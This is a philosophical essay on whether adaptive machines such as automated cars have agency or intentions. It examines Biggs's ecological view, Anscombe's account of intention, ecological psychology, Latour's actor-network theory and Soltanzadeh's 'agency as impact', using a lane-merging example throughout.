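# Judging a machine's agency and intentions by its effects on other people's decisions and surroundings

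## What it means to judge a machine's intentions by its effects on others

An agent is a being that can act. An intention is what an agent aims at in acting, or has committed itself to doing later, as distinct from what it merely causes or foresees. Philosophers developed both ideas mainly with humans in mind. Robots and automated vehicles raise the question of whether the ideas also apply to machines. The hard cases are adaptive machines, whose behaviour changes with what they encounter in ways their programmers did not specify case by case.

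Some philosophers judge a machine's agency and intentions by its internal states or by how its parts work together. Others start from its effects on other people. A robot moving about a hospital corridor, for example, changes what the nurses have to allow for when they plan their own movements, whether or not anything in it resembles a human mind. Biggs (2019), in *Non-human Intention and Meaning-Making*, takes this second approach and sees no benefit in separating such machines from human agents. This approach raises the question of whether a machine that changes other people's decisions is therefore an agent, or intended the change.

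### One merge, three cars

A woman is driving along a motorway and plans to hold her speed. An automated car in the next lane moves across into the space ahead of her, and she has to change her plan, so she brakes. The car might have come to make that move in any of these ways:

- The *fixed car* keeps to its programmed path. It crosses at a set point and a set speed, whoever is there. It is not an adaptive machine at all.
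- The *reactive car* adjusts to other drivers' moves without considering how they will respond to its own. It forecasts where she is heading and crosses when the forecast leaves room.
- The *influencing car* picks its move because it expects her to yield. The gap is too short if she holds her speed, and the car crosses anyway.

Here, "expects" refers only to a computation and doesn't imply that the car has intentions. The car's planning program contains a model of the driver, calculates what she will probably do after each move the car could make, and ranks the moves by the result.

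The planning program gives a score, *R*(*a*, *h*), to each pair of moves, where *a* is the car's move and *h* is the other driver's. The reactive car's program makes a single forecast of her move, *ĥ*, and picks the *a* that maximises *R*(*a*, *ĥ*). The forecast stays the same whichever *a* the program is considering. The influencing car's program instead predicts her response to each possible move, *h*(*a*), and picks the *a* that maximises *R*(*a*, *h*(*a*)). The score for each move therefore takes into account any braking that the move is predicted to cause. This doesn't settle whether the braking is an intended effect or only a side effect, meaning a result that gave no reason for choosing the move.

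Both of these cars have counterparts in robotics research. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues observed that automated cars had traditionally predicted other drivers' paths and planned to stay out of the way, which made their driving defensive and hard to interpret. But a car's actions change what other drivers do "whether the car is aware of it or not", and the group built a planner that uses this effect. In one scenario, the car merges ahead of a human driver, relying on a prediction that she will brake. In another, the car backs up at a four-way stop so that the human will go first.

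In a later, longer paper, *Planning for Cars that Coordinate with People*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) modelled the human driver as someone who maximises her own utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) with some noise, and treated her driving as evidence about what that function is. The resulting planner was more efficient than one that treats the person as a moving obstacle. It could also aim at a chosen effect, such as getting her to switch lanes. Some of its behaviour looks a good deal like communication. For example, the car inches forward at an intersection to find out whether it can go through. The optimisation produced that signal without anyone programming it by hand.

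All three cars change what the woman must plan around. The fixed car and the influencing car both take away the space ahead of her, and if she brakes equally hard for both, the effect alone does not distinguish them. A lorry tyre lying in the lane would also have made her brake. So anyone who wants to infer intentions from effects has to say which effects count, or what else must be true of the thing that produces them.

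### Things that respond

Over repeated encounters, the cars do begin to differ for her, because they call for different kinds of planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with a puzzle about three bridges across a river. The first is safe, rocks sometimes fall on the second, and cobras live on the third. A traveller can watch the rocks and the snakes, estimate a 10% chance of death by rockfall and a 20% chance of a snakebite, and rank the bridges. If the safe bridge is a day's hike away, he has to weigh the hike against the risk, but the problem is still of the same type because the rocks and the snakes have no interest in his plans.

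Now suppose he is a fugitive, and an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank at whichever bridge she thinks he will choose. The safe bridge is a bad choice because it is the obvious one, so perhaps he should risk the rocks. But she can work that out too and wait for him there. Then he should try the cobras, unless she has also thought of that. His best choice depends on what she expects him to do, which in turn depends on what she thinks he expects.

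The traveller's first problem has a *parametric* setting because he can treat everything around him as fixed, even where he knows only probabilities. The fugitive's setting is *strategic* because it contains someone whose behaviour depends on what she expects the fugitive to do. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the social theorist Elster applies both terms to evolution, where a population of organisms may face constant surroundings or other organisms that evolve in response to it. He adds a third case, an environment that changes independently of the population, as a climate may.

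A car that follows a fixed path is like the climate, in that its movement doesn't depend on what the other driver does. Once she knows its path, she can plan around it. A car designed to influence her puts her in a position more like the fugitive's, because its plan depends on her yielding. If she speeds up early and the program revises its model of her, the car's best move may change, which gives a driver who knows this a reason to bluff.

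The reactive car is hard to classify. Its path depends on what she does, and she may learn that she can hold it off by closing the gap. But its program treats her the way the traveller treats the rocks, as something to predict and avoid. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2018), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, report the usual criterion, which is that strategic agents, unlike nonstrategic ones, respond to beliefs about what others will do. They also point out how hard it has been to make this criterion precise. If a forecast of her path counts as a belief about what she will do, the reactive car is strategic, although its program never allows for the possibility that she is responding to the car.

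Something can clearly respond to others without having intentions. Species adapt to one another, so each is part of an environment that responds to the others, but Elster calls this only "quasi-strategic" and argues that the capacity for truly strategic behaviour is unique to humans. In his account, natural selection can simulate intention to some extent, but it cannot wait or accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

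### Two senses of "agency"

"Agent" has a broad and a narrow sense, and much apparent disagreement about machines comes from confusing the two. In the broad sense, an agent is anything that makes a difference to what happens, whatever causes its behaviour. In the narrow sense, an agent is something that can act intentionally. The distinction is standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the narrow sense back to Aristotle and Hume. The narrow sense owes its present standing to Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and to Donald Davidson's work a few years later.

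All three cars are agents in the broad sense, but so are the lorry tyre and the falling rocks, so calling a machine an agent in this sense tells us little about it. Whether any machine is an agent in the narrow sense is disputed. In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) argues that neither notion distinguishes between AI systems, since on his reading all of them meet the broad one and none meet the narrow one. He proposes a graded scale in between. The broad notion he ends up testing is stricter than merely making a difference to what happens. It requires a system to be distinct from its surroundings and to regulate its interactions with them according to some goal, which a living cell can do and a rock cannot.

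Agents in the narrow sense also do many things unintentionally. For example, someone might turn on a light at night and unknowingly alert a burglar. Anscombe and Davidson treat this as a single event with two descriptions. The act is intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the burglar". Similarly, if a human were driving the merging car, his act might be intentional under the description "moving into the lane" but not under "making her brake". Proving that something is an agent, even in the narrow sense, therefore wouldn't show whether it intended this particular effect.

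### Anscombe's three headings

What "intentionally" means is the subject of Anscombe's book, and she begins by setting out three ways in which people ordinarily speak of intention. In her order, they are:

1. *Expression of intention for the future.* Someone says, "I'm going for a walk."
2. *Intentional action.* Someone puts a cup down on the table on purpose.
3. *The intention with which someone acts.* Someone opens a window in order to let a wasp out.

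Anscombe's first heading, the expression of intention, concerns something people say. Many later philosophers have replaced it with *having* an intention, a change that *Anscombe on the Expression of Intention* examines. The order also varies, with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) placing intentional action last. Anscombe's starting point matters because it requires comparing expressions of intention with predictions. "I'm going for a walk" and "I'm going to sneeze" have the same grammar, but Anscombe distinguishes them by the kind of justification the speaker could offer, which is a reason for acting in the first case and evidence in the second. Automated cars already raise a version of this puzzle, since a dashboard display that reads "merging left" could be a forecast of what the car will do or perhaps an expression of intention.

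Anscombe identifies intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies, in which the answer is a reason for acting. Someone who replies "I didn't know I was doing that" is denying that the question applies. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" does answer a "Why?", but it gives a cause rather than a reason.

Answers to that question often lead to the third heading, and they form chains. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, give the example of a man moving a pencil across a page. If we ask why he is moving it, the answer is to draw a robot. If we ask why he is drawing a robot, the answer is to express his enthusiasm about how humans and AI interact. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is doing and an intention behind the previous action.

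Anscombe thought it implausible that "intention" has three different meanings. She also warned that a philosopher who takes one heading for the whole topic will probably say things that are false under another. For example, "Intention always concerns the future" sounds right for someone announcing a walk, but an action can be intentional without concerning the future in any way. The same warning applies to machines. The influencing car seems to fit the third heading, because it is easy to say that it moved over in order to make her brake. It is much less clear that anything it does falls under the first. To assess a claim that a machine "has intentions", we need to know which heading the claim falls under.

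### Three questions, four positions

We can ask whether the car is an agent, whether it intended to make her brake, and whether it is responsible for what happened next. Discussions of machines tend to merge these questions. Biggs moves from a robot's adaptive behaviour to its intentions, and then to its responsibility for its decisions. Longin writes that if artificial systems counted as agents, they could be moral agents and bear responsibility for what they do.

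None of these steps is automatic. The falling rock is an agent in the broad sense and intends nothing. The person who turned on the light is an agent in the narrow sense and did not intend to alert anyone. A small child who throws a ball at a window on purpose intends to hit it, and the parents pay for the glass. Responsibility can also turn up where intention is missing: a driver who drifts across a lane while reading a text message never meant to make anybody brake, but he is still to blame for the collision. ("Responsible" here means answerable. In the purely causal sense the lorry tyre is responsible for the traffic jam, and nobody proposes to hold it to account.)

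Most of the philosophical dispute concerns agency and intention, and the main positions on them are these:

- On the *ecological view*, intention belongs to acting in a setting that people and machines share, and is not a private inner power.
- *Relational views* make agency depend on an entity's relations to others and not on its intrinsic capacities.
- *Inner-state views* require certain states or a certain organisation in the agent itself, such as desires and beliefs that cause the action, a knowledge of what one is doing that does not rest on observation, or plans that guide later choices.
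- On the *interpretive view*, whose best-known defender is Daniel Dennett, a system has intentions if describing it that way explains and predicts its behaviour well.

The ecological view is a relational view, but not all relational views attribute intentional agency to machines. Zhang and Varshney tie intentional agency to relationships with others who can interpret a person's reasons and respond to them. They conclude that AI systems cannot take part in such relationships because the systems lack the consciousness that a real exchange of reasons requires. Biggs also starts from the world that people share with others, but he concludes that robots can take part in it.

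## The ecological view: intention as a by-product of acting in a shared setting

Biggs writes about social robots, which work among people and often go unnoticed. He thinks philosophers have treated intention as a superior power that humans have and machines lack. He would rather treat it as arising wherever agents act among other agents, and he calls intention and meaning-making "environmental by-products of agency".

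He uses *meaning-making* to mean working out what a situation implies for one's goals. Suppose a robot has to fetch a box that is not where it should be. A robot without intelligence goes through its programmed movements and fails. For a more intelligent robot, the situation means that the job now takes different movements. Among people, the meaning may also include who else is around and what they are trying to do.

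### The argument in steps

Biggs doesn't set out his argument in order, but it comes to this:

1. A person who wants to get something done has to read her surroundings. She needs to know what is there, what might get in her way and what will follow if she acts.
2. Her surroundings now contain adaptive machines, which change them and respond to what she does.
3. So she has to predict the machines if her plans are to succeed, and this means taking account of each machine's "apparent worldview".
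4. The machines are in the same position. To reach their objectives among people, they have to predict people.
5. Intention and meaning-making therefore belong to the setting that people and machines share, and are not a private capacity of one party.
6. Reserving the two words for humans gains us nothing.

People clearly plan by reading their surroundings, and the merging car shows that machines now change those surroundings. Biggs perhaps overstates how new this is when he describes the older picture as one in which the world is largely passive. Shepherds have always had to plan around their dogs, and riders around their horses.

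### Storms and crowds

At one point, Biggs infers a machine's intentions directly from its effect on us. He argues that artificial agents "can clearly be said to themselves have intention" because they act dynamically and affect our view of what we can do.

A storm does both of these things. It changes course, and a skipper who ignores it may never reach port. She has to predict where it will go and may alter her route several times as it moves, but nobody concludes that the storm intends to keep her at sea. McGann's *Situated Agency* distinguishes behaviour from action. A weather system behaves, because it crosses the landscape and produces rain through its own activity. It does not act, because an action can succeed or fail, and nothing a storm does counts as either.

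A crowd is a harder case because it responds. When a taxi driver edges into a street full of people leaving a stadium, they part around the car, close up behind it and hold her up for ten minutes. Everyone there has intentions, and she has to predict them all at once. It still doesn't follow that the crowd, or anyone in it, intended to delay her.

Biggs could answer that a storm has no objective and a crowd has no single one. He connects intention with purposive action and contrasts the new machines with a Newtonian world that makes no decisions of its own. This answer works, but it relies on facts about the machine, namely that it has an objective and changes its methods when the old ones stop working.

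We can test how much the shared setting contributes by taking it away. Suppose the box-fetching robot is alone in a locked warehouse. It still searches for the missing box and steers around a pallet that has fallen in its path. If it had intentions in a hospital corridor, it would be odd for it to lose them in the warehouse. A hospital lift, by contrast, shares its setting with staff who plan around it all day, but it has no intentions. The shared setting does give the robot things to intend, since it cannot aim to get past a nurse where there are no nurses.

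We can also distinguish the machine from the storm by how we predict each one. We predict a storm from wind and pressure, but Biggs thinks we predict a machine by considering how the world looks from its point of view. If that is the difference, he is defending a form of the interpretive view, and his case depends on how well we can predict machines this way.

### Meaning and prediction

Biggs uses "meaning" in a modest sense, in which X means Y if X indicates Y, or if we infer from X that Y will come about. For example, brake lights mean that the car in front will slow down. A machine makes meaning when it connects an indicator with what usually follows and adapts its behaviour accordingly. Biggs compares this with Hume's account of causation as "constant conjunction" and sees no need to suppose a ghost in the machine.

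Many machines do this, but so do much simpler things. McGann (2014), in *Enacting a social ecology*, describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food. It tumbles at random until it encounters sucrose, then tends to swim steadily towards where there is more. On Biggs's definition, the bacterium is making meaning. McGann would accept something like this, since he uses the example to illustrate what he calls sense-making. But if a bacterium can make meaning, making meaning falls far short of having the kind of intentions that philosophers have discussed in humans.

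The definition also leaves out part of what people ordinarily call meaning. A driver who flashes her headlights may mean "after you", while the other driver takes the flash as a warning. Biggs's account covers what the flash indicated to him but not what she meant by it.

To infer that Y will come about is to predict it, so on this account of meaning Biggs needs machines that can predict. Earlier in the chapter he seems to deny this. He writes there that Anscombe's first category apparently remains unchanged because "there is no need to infer that artificial agents have a ...". Later he writes that a robot dealing with moving obstacles "must anticipate -- that is to say, predict -- what will happen" if it takes one course or another.

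The two passages can just about be reconciled. The earlier one may mean only that observers can talk about a machine's intentions without first checking whether it predicts anything, and the later one that a machine that didn't predict would fail. In that case, the observers are assuming something that could turn out to be false. If the passages do conflict, Biggs has to give up one of them.

If he drops the claim that machines must predict us, they need only affect us and adapt. But he then loses the idea that people and machines are in the same position, as well as his account of meaning. The remaining argument would apply equally to species that adapt to one another, whose behaviour Elster was careful to call only "quasi-strategic".

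If he keeps it, the argument still holds for machines that really do predict, and this is the better version. But a single encounter may not show whether a machine predicts, as the merging cars illustrate. To find out, somebody has to examine the planning program, and Biggs wanted an account of intention that didn't depend on the inner workings of one party.

Predicting an event is also not enough for intending it. A computer that forecasts tomorrow's rain has no intentions about the weather. Biggs conflates intention and prediction, which Anscombe distinguished, when he refers to the "future prediction embodied in the intention".

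### The transparent agent

Biggs is most interested in what he calls a *transparent agent*, one that people fail to distinguish from a human because nothing about the situation prompts them to try. Someone who messages a pharmacy about a late prescription wants to know when it will arrive, and may never wonder whether a human is replying.

He contrasts this with Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which an interrogator asks questions to work out whether a person or a machine is answering. In Biggs's scenario, that question arises only when something goes wrong, for instance when a robot misleads a person into doing something she would not otherwise have done. An agent could therefore be transparent even if it would fail Turing's test within a minute. The merging car may well be transparent in this sense, because at motorway speed the woman sees a car and has no reason to ask what is steering it.

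This describes well how people often encounter machines, but it is weak evidence that the machines have intentions. Transparency depends on what the people nearby are paying attention to. Passengers follow a recorded station announcement without asking whether it is live, and the recording has no intentions. Biggs himself says that in a seamless interaction the issues of intention and responsibility are "indeterminable", which gives us no grounds to conclude that the machine has intentions. Yet he later describes people in such interactions as "only aware of the agency, the purposiveness, and the responsibility", as if these were there to notice.

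### Reserving intention for humans

Biggs lists Anscombe's three categories as intentions to act, intention in acting, and intentional action. Her first heading was the *expression* of intention, which a robot that says nothing would not easily fit. Biggs's substitute requires only a plan. He also moves intentional action from second place to third. The intention *with which* someone acts, which seems to suit the influencing car best, has no clear place in his list unless "intention in acting" is his version of it.

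He also wavers over where the robots belong. He first grants them a category of "inorganic intentionality" that is "perhaps additional" to Anscombe's three, but soon after puts them in category 1. The difference matters because robots in category 1 would have to satisfy Anscombe's account of that kind of intention, while a new category would leave her account of the existing three unchanged.

Anscombe also allowed that animals have intentions and denied only that they express them. Richter, in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It*, discusses the difficulty this creates. Richard Moran and Martin Stone explain her denial by stressing language, but so heavily that any attribution of intentions to animals begins to look arbitrary. Martin Gustafsson's solution appeals to biology, and it is hard to see how that would support attributing intentions to a robot.

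Biggs asks what the point of distinguishing humans from machines would be, and his own chapter suggests a practical one. He thinks that a robot adapts by changing its means but probably not its overall aim, whereas people sometimes change their minds about what to do. For example, a nurse who needs help lifting a patient can ask a passing porter to leave his trolley, but if a robot is coming down the corridor, she may do better to step out of its way.

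### Affordances

Biggs calls his theory ecological but does not draw on the psychologists who had long used the word. His four references are to Anscombe, Hume, Turing, and Latour and Woolgar's study of scientists in a laboratory. Those psychologists offer a more detailed account of how agents and their surroundings depend on each other, and some of it supports his theory.

The psychologist James J. Gibson invented the noun *affordance* for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, gives the ground as an example. A surface affords support if it is level, flat, large and rigid enough for the animal. A pond supports a water bug but not a horse. If the surface is also at the animal's knee height, it affords sitting, and that height is lower for a child than for an adult. An affordance is therefore a fact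 about the environment and the animal together, and Gibson thought it did not fit the usual division between objective and subjective.

Other animals and people provide the richest affordances because they respond. The actions that a buyer and a seller make possible for each other are interdependent. Gibson wrote that "behavior affords behavior," and he thought all of psychology and social science elaborates this fact.

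A gap on the motorway may let a car merge but not a long lorry. The influencing car can merge into its gap only because the woman can brake, so her braking is part of what the road offers the car. This fits well with Biggs's view that other agents are part of the surroundings in which we plan, and that what a situation means to us is not a private matter.

But Gibson disagreed with Biggs's starting idea that people project meanings onto the world according to their interests. He thought a person's needs do not give an object its affordances. A postbox affords letter-posting to people in a community with a postal system, even those with no letter to send today.

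Inference is another point of disagreement, because Gibson held that animals perceive affordances directly. McGann gives the standard example of a driver about to collide with an object. As she nears it, its visible texture spreads out at a rate directly related to the time left before impact. She can brake by that rate alone, without modelling the scene or calculating the time. Biggs takes a machine's adaptive behaviour to confirm that it "has a model of what will happen". Gibson's followers deny that well-adapted behaviour shows this, and an engineer could build a car that brakes on the same cue.

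Gibson also thought the difference between agents and other things was important. He wrote that infants learn almost immediately to tell people and animals from plants and nonliving things, because people and animals start their own movements and respond when touched. A robot can do both, so an infant might group it with animals. But Gibson insisted that a thing may not look like what it is. People walk into closed glass doors because the light reaching their eyes is much the same as from an open doorway. A transparent agent could mislead people in the same way.

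### Behaviour settings

In 1947 the psychologists Roger Barker and Herbert Wright opened a field station in Oskaloosa, Kansas, to record what children did in the course of a day. Segundo-Ortin and Kalis describe the findings in *Agency in Behavior Settings*. Barker and Wright had assumed that they could trace the pattern in a child's behaviour to what other people had just said or done. According to McGann, this accounted for only about half of the behaviour they observed. Different children in the same place behaved more alike than one child did in different places. For many aspects of behaviour, knowing that a child was in an arithmetic class or a drugstore was more useful than knowing which child it was.

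Barker called these places *behaviour settings*. Each combines a standing pattern of behaviour with physical surroundings that fit it, as desks and a blackboard fit a lesson. Participants keep the setting going by what they do, and the setting constrains them in turn, partly because they correct one another and themselves. They often fill roles, such as teacher or waiter, that someone else could take over.

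Barker's findings support Biggs in one respect. If the setting accounts for much of what people do, much of what looks like private purpose comes from where they are. A machine that takes over a porter's role also takes over much of the pattern of behaviour that goes with it. But the better a setting predicts what its occupants do, the less their behaviour reveals about any one of them. For example, every car moves over when its lane ends, whether a person or a fixed program is steering.

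Behaviour settings also pose a difficulty for the claim that affecting other people's decisions is enough for agency. A setting changes what people do more reliably than most of its occupants can, so by that standard a motorway would be a better candidate for an agent than any car on it. McGann considers whether settings could be agents and counts their static boundaries, such as classroom walls, against the idea, but leaves open whether a larger institution might be one.

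Harry Heft, an ecological psychologist who has developed Barker's work, thought it gave individuals too small a role. It made no predictions about any particular person, and people join, leave and alter settings to suit their own goals, as well as fitting into them. Heft used Gibson's ideas to address this, describing agency as *selective control*, an individual's control over which affordances she perceives and acts on.

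Selection matters because any place affords more actions than one person can take. A knife affords both chopping and prising the lid off a tin. In 1989 Heft argued that what a cook perceives in the knife depends on what she intends. In his view, her intention is a possibility that she can realise only by acting in an actual situation, not a representation in her head. Another Gibsonian, Edward Reed, described intentions as patterns in the way an animal organises its actions. They are directed at objects, persist until the animal fulfils them, and survive a change of strategy when something unexpected happens. The robot looking for its box seems to fit that description, which is probably the best support Biggs could find in this literature.

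Heft and Reed both made intentions depend on the available affordances. Segundo-Ortin and Kalis (2022), in *Intentions in Ecological Psychology*, object with another kitchen example, in which someone has stolen all the knives. The cook is searching the kitchen because she still intends to chop an onion, although nothing there affords cutting. Her surroundings limit how she can carry out her intention, but she still has it. Biggs's missing box raises the same problem for his view. If the robot keeps searching after the box is no longer available in its surroundings, something about the robot must sustain the search.

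This need not make intention an inner picture of a goal. Segundo-Ortin and Kalis look to Anscombe for an alternative. *Distal Engagement* (Brancazio and Segundo Ortin, 2020) treats intentions for distant goals as a practice that language makes possible, rather than an entity in the mind. That would keep intention public, but only for agents who take part in the practice.

Heft still had to explain how a setting can constrain people without determining what they do. He proposed that individual agency emerges within a larger system, taking as his model Edwin Hutchins's study of an airliner cockpit, in which the pilots and their instruments together keep track of safe landing speeds. Segundo-Ortin and Kalis reply that the pilots are already agents, who can follow the procedure or improvise, so appealing to the system does not explain where agency comes from. Heft also turned to dynamical systems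 theory, which provides mathematical tools for modelling things that change lawfully over time. Those tools apply to a hurricane as well as to a person, so we cannot use them alone to determine which of the two is an agent.

### Agency that "holds in situations"

McGann goes further than Heft and argues that agency "holds in situations", as a relation between an agent and its environment. One of his examples is a tailor cutting cloth. Her trade, current fashion and the fabric in front of her all help set the standards for a good cut. She doesn't carry all of these standards in her head, so an account of her alone would leave out part of what makes her movements an action that can go well or badly.

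This supports Biggs's claim that intention is not purely private, but it doesn't mean that everything taking part in a situation is an agent. McGann says that the situations must contain agents. His conditions for being an agent come from enactivism, which traces the mind to the way living things sustain themselves, and a car would have to meet those conditions too. He also warns that thinking of agency as distributed may lead us to think that it has disappeared. McGann's *Convergently Emergent* (2020) describes the same worry as a dispute between two schools. Enactivists complain that ecological psychologists put too much weight on the environment, while ecological psychologists complain that enactivists put too much on the agent. The enactivists' complaint also applies to Biggs, who says little about what a machine must be like to have intentions.

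Segundo-Ortin and Kalis want to treat agency as situated while still attributing it to individuals. They borrow the philosopher Victoria McGeer's idea of *mindshaping*, in which children learn what it is to want or intend something because other people hold them to it. For example, a parent might tell a child who has asked for a sandwich that she should now eat it. The norms children learn this way belong to particular settings, so thinking like a rugby player makes sense on a rugby pitch but very little sense in a grocer's.

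On this account the shared setting matters even more than it does for Biggs, because it helps to form the agent. The agent gains the capacity to regulate its own thought and action by norms, and to criticise those norms or make excuses for breaking them. Although they start from the ecological tradition, Segundo-Ortin and Kalis believe that only humans have this capacity.

### The three cars

Biggs's statements conflict on whether the fixed car has an intention. He writes that intention applies wherever there is purposive action to meet an objective, and that "any kind of programmed objective" counts. The fixed car is programmed to reach the next lane, so it would have an intention. But elsewhere he excludes machines that "mindlessly" carry out direct programming. The exclusion fits his argument better, because the fixed car doesn't infer anything from its surroundings or adapt to them.

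The reactive car does both, so by Biggs's standards it makes meaning and intends to change lanes. The influencing car meets those standards more fully, because Biggs requires a robot to predict what will happen if it takes one course or another, and only the influencing car's program predicts how the woman will respond to each course.

The other situational accounts give less support for attributing agency to the cars. All three cars drive in a setting with norms, where a merge can go well or badly, but McGann holds that a car acts only if it meets the conditions for being an agent. As described, none of the three could offer an excuse for cutting in, so none has the capacity that Segundo-Ortin and Kalis consider distinctive of human agency.

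Whether the influencing car intended to make the woman brake is a separate question. Biggs accepts that a robot's actions may have intended or unintended consequences but offers no test for telling them apart.

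## Relational views: agency as making a difference, or as something others grant

Biggs wanted to show that robots have intentions. Most writers who define agency by relations leave intention out and argue only that an account of how something came about should mention the machines, tools and even lumps of concrete that contributed to it.

Relational views of agency differ on which relation matters. In actor-network theory, an agent is whatever makes a difference within a network of people and things. The anthropologist Alfred Gell looked at how people infer from an object that someone intended to affect them. Some sociologists treat agency as a status that people grant or withhold.

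### The door-closer on strike

In *Where are the missing masses, sociology of a few mundane artefacts*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour used a handwritten notice on a door at La Villette in Paris to show what his colleagues were leaving out. Someone had posted it on a freezing February day to announce that the "groom" was on strike and to beg people to keep the door closed. The groom was an automatic door-closer that had stopped working.

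Latour thought that sociologists who study only people will never find everything that keeps people in order. He compared the neglected objects to the missing mass that cosmologists were searching for. A door, for example, lets people into a building and keeps the cold out, but only if somebody shuts it. The owners can train every visitor, pay a porter or fit a spring. A spring shuts the door without wages, but it slams on anyone who is slow. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but a small child may not be able to push the door open against it. Either device affects who comes in and how they walk, and when it breaks, people have to appeal to one another's manners.

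Latour later defined an actor as anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs. A researcher can check this by asking whether events would go differently without the thing. He objected that if we reserve action in advance for humans with intentions, we can't see how a hammer, a basket or a cat could act, though he wasn't claiming that a door-closer wants the door shut.

This research method uses the broad sense of agency, so all three merging cars count as agents, as does the lorry tyre. In *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model*, Puzio draws on actor-network theory to discuss the programs behind chatbots, and criticises the usual debate for concentrating on the individual model's properties. Studying the surrounding network may well explain more of what such a program brings about, but it won't show which of those effects, if any, the program intended, because the method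 doesn't test for intention.

### The speed bump and the police officer

A speed bump slows traffic where a police officer would otherwise have to stand. Kirchhoff, in *Material Agency*, discusses this example of Latour's and distinguishes two claims about what objects contribute. Suppose a technology X and a person Y together carry out an activity A:

- On the *strong thesis*, if X plays the same functional role in A that we would normally give to Y, there is no difference in principle between their contributions.
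- On the *weak thesis*, X and Y form a causally coupled system. An explanation of A that leaves out X misses something that changed A, but the human body still makes a contribution of its own that no object replaces.

Kirchhoff attributes the strong thesis to Latour and defends the weak one. One of his examples is a blind man finding his way with a cane. What the man can feel through it depends on the cane's shape and texture and on his grip and posture. Kirchhoff holds that the cane's agency arises only in use, from the cane and the man's body together, and is not stored in the cane's material.

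The weak thesis is more convincing, because the strong one works only if we define the role narrowly. The speed bump and the officer fill the same role if that role is only to slow cars, but the officer can also wave an ambulance through.

Kirchhoff also proposes two conditions for attributing agency to material things. They must exist in the world alongside people, animals and plants, and they must affect how people perceive and understand that world. He considers each condition necessary and the two together sufficient. But he states both as truths about *all* material things, and his examples range from an axe to the hole in the ozone layer, so the conditions can't distinguish an adaptive machine from a pebble. He also insists that the agency of objects differs in kind from human agency. So even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the merging car has the same kind of agency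 as the woman in the next lane.

The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek holds a similar view. An ultrasound scan can present expectant parents with a moral decision about the pregnancy that they might never have faced otherwise, so the scanner helps shape their choice. Verbeek attributes agency to such combinations of people and technology, though he still distinguishes the humans who act from the things among which they act. The physicist and philosopher Karen Barad goes further, in a line that the anthropologist Lucy Suchman often quotes: "Agency is not an attribute, but the ongoing reconfiguring of the world." For Barad, separate entities result from relations, so a car has no agency of its own for us to assess.

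### Where the network ends

If only the combination has agency, we need to know where the combination stops. The philosopher Soltanzadeh raised this problem in 2024 with the example of a soldier who watches a radar screen for incoming missiles. On the combination view, only the soldier and radar together are an agent. But a commander uses their reports to fire an anti-missile system, so the pair is part of a military unit, and only the unit is an agent. The unit is in turn part of an army, which may be part of an alliance. Each time we notice a larger combination, everything inside it loses its agency, which doesn't help a court decide what particular people did.

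The objection is probably stronger against Barad than against Latour, whose definition allows a single hammer to be an actor. Soltanzadeh proposes attributing agency at every level at once. The radar is an agent because it changes what the soldier perceives. The soldier and radar together are an agent because they change what the commander believes, and the unit is an agent because it changes what other units do. Each needs relations to others to be an agent, but the agency belongs to the radar, the pair or the unit, not to the relation.

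### Agency as impact

Soltanzadeh's account, which he calls "agency as impact", began with a worry about policy. Rules for AI often require a human to oversee the machine, on the assumption that a human's capacities for rational thought and moral judgement will keep the system under control.

He thinks this assumption fails in practice. A person and an instrument may produce a decision together, so that nobody can trace it to one of them. Working with a machine can also erode the skills the overseer needs. And an operator who can step in sensibly can also get tired, frightened or careless, and we can't tell from her capacities alone which of these will happen.

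So he defines agents by their impact. He wants a concept that helps explain how people and machines interact and how to govern them. He doesn't claim to have discovered what agency really is, and he accepts that a capacity-based definition suits human rights better.

If having an impact were enough for agency, a small asteroid that hit a planet outside the Milky Way would be an agent, and there seems little point in calling it one. Soltanzadeh excludes it by considering the people who attribute agency, rather than by looking for thoughts or intentions inside the asteroid. He counts an impact only if it belongs to those people's reality. Following the pragmatists William James and John Dewey, he uses "reality" to mean whatever plays a part in a person's experience and activities, which the asteroid does not do for anyone.

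For Soltanzadeh, an alien hermit who lives on a remote planet and spends its life contemplating its solitude is not an agent, however clever it is. On a capacity-based view, the hermit is an agent if it has the right kind of mind.

In Soltanzadeh's view, a thing can gain or lose agency without changing. Suppose a patient has an ultrasound scan, and the first doctor ignores the images and relies on her own judgement. A second doctor bases his diagnosis on the same images. The ultrasound system is an agent in the second consultation but not in the first. Soltanzadeh applies this to people as well. A technician whose ideas about responsible design influence decisions at one company may have no influence at another, so she may be an agent at the first company but not at the second.

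Agency also comes in degrees. If a group of tourists keep letting one bossy member choose the route, that person has more agency than the others. In larger systems the parts do different jobs, so Soltanzadeh distinguishes six *channels of impact*. The merging car provides an example of each:

| Channel | What an entity contributes through it | Example from the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | Intentions about what the whole system should achieve | A passenger tells the car where to go |
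| Sensation | Information about the surroundings | Cameras locate the woman's car |
| Evaluation | An interpretation of that information | The planning program forecasts her movements |
| Action | A change in the world, with or without intention | The car crosses into the gap |
| Design | What the equipment can do and how people have to use it | Engineers write the score that ranks possible moves |
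| Regulation | Rules, from workplace codes to statutes | Traffic law settles who should give way |

The first four channels operate while people are using the system. To see the effect of design and regulation, we have to look further back in time and at people who may be far away. Regulation has more impact where someone enforces it.

People have traditionally considered goal setting the most influential channel, which is why a commander who orders a strike seems to have more agency than the soldier who carries it out. Soltanzadeh thinks AI may change this ranking. If the commander approves whatever a targeting system recommends, the system has more agency, although the commander formally decides.

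### Dice and unnoticed programs

Soltanzadeh accepts that, on this account, a pair of dice can be an agent if someone uses them to make decisions, whether in a board game or in choosing what to wear. He could add that calling dice agents does no harm, since the degrees and channels still separate them from more interesting cases.

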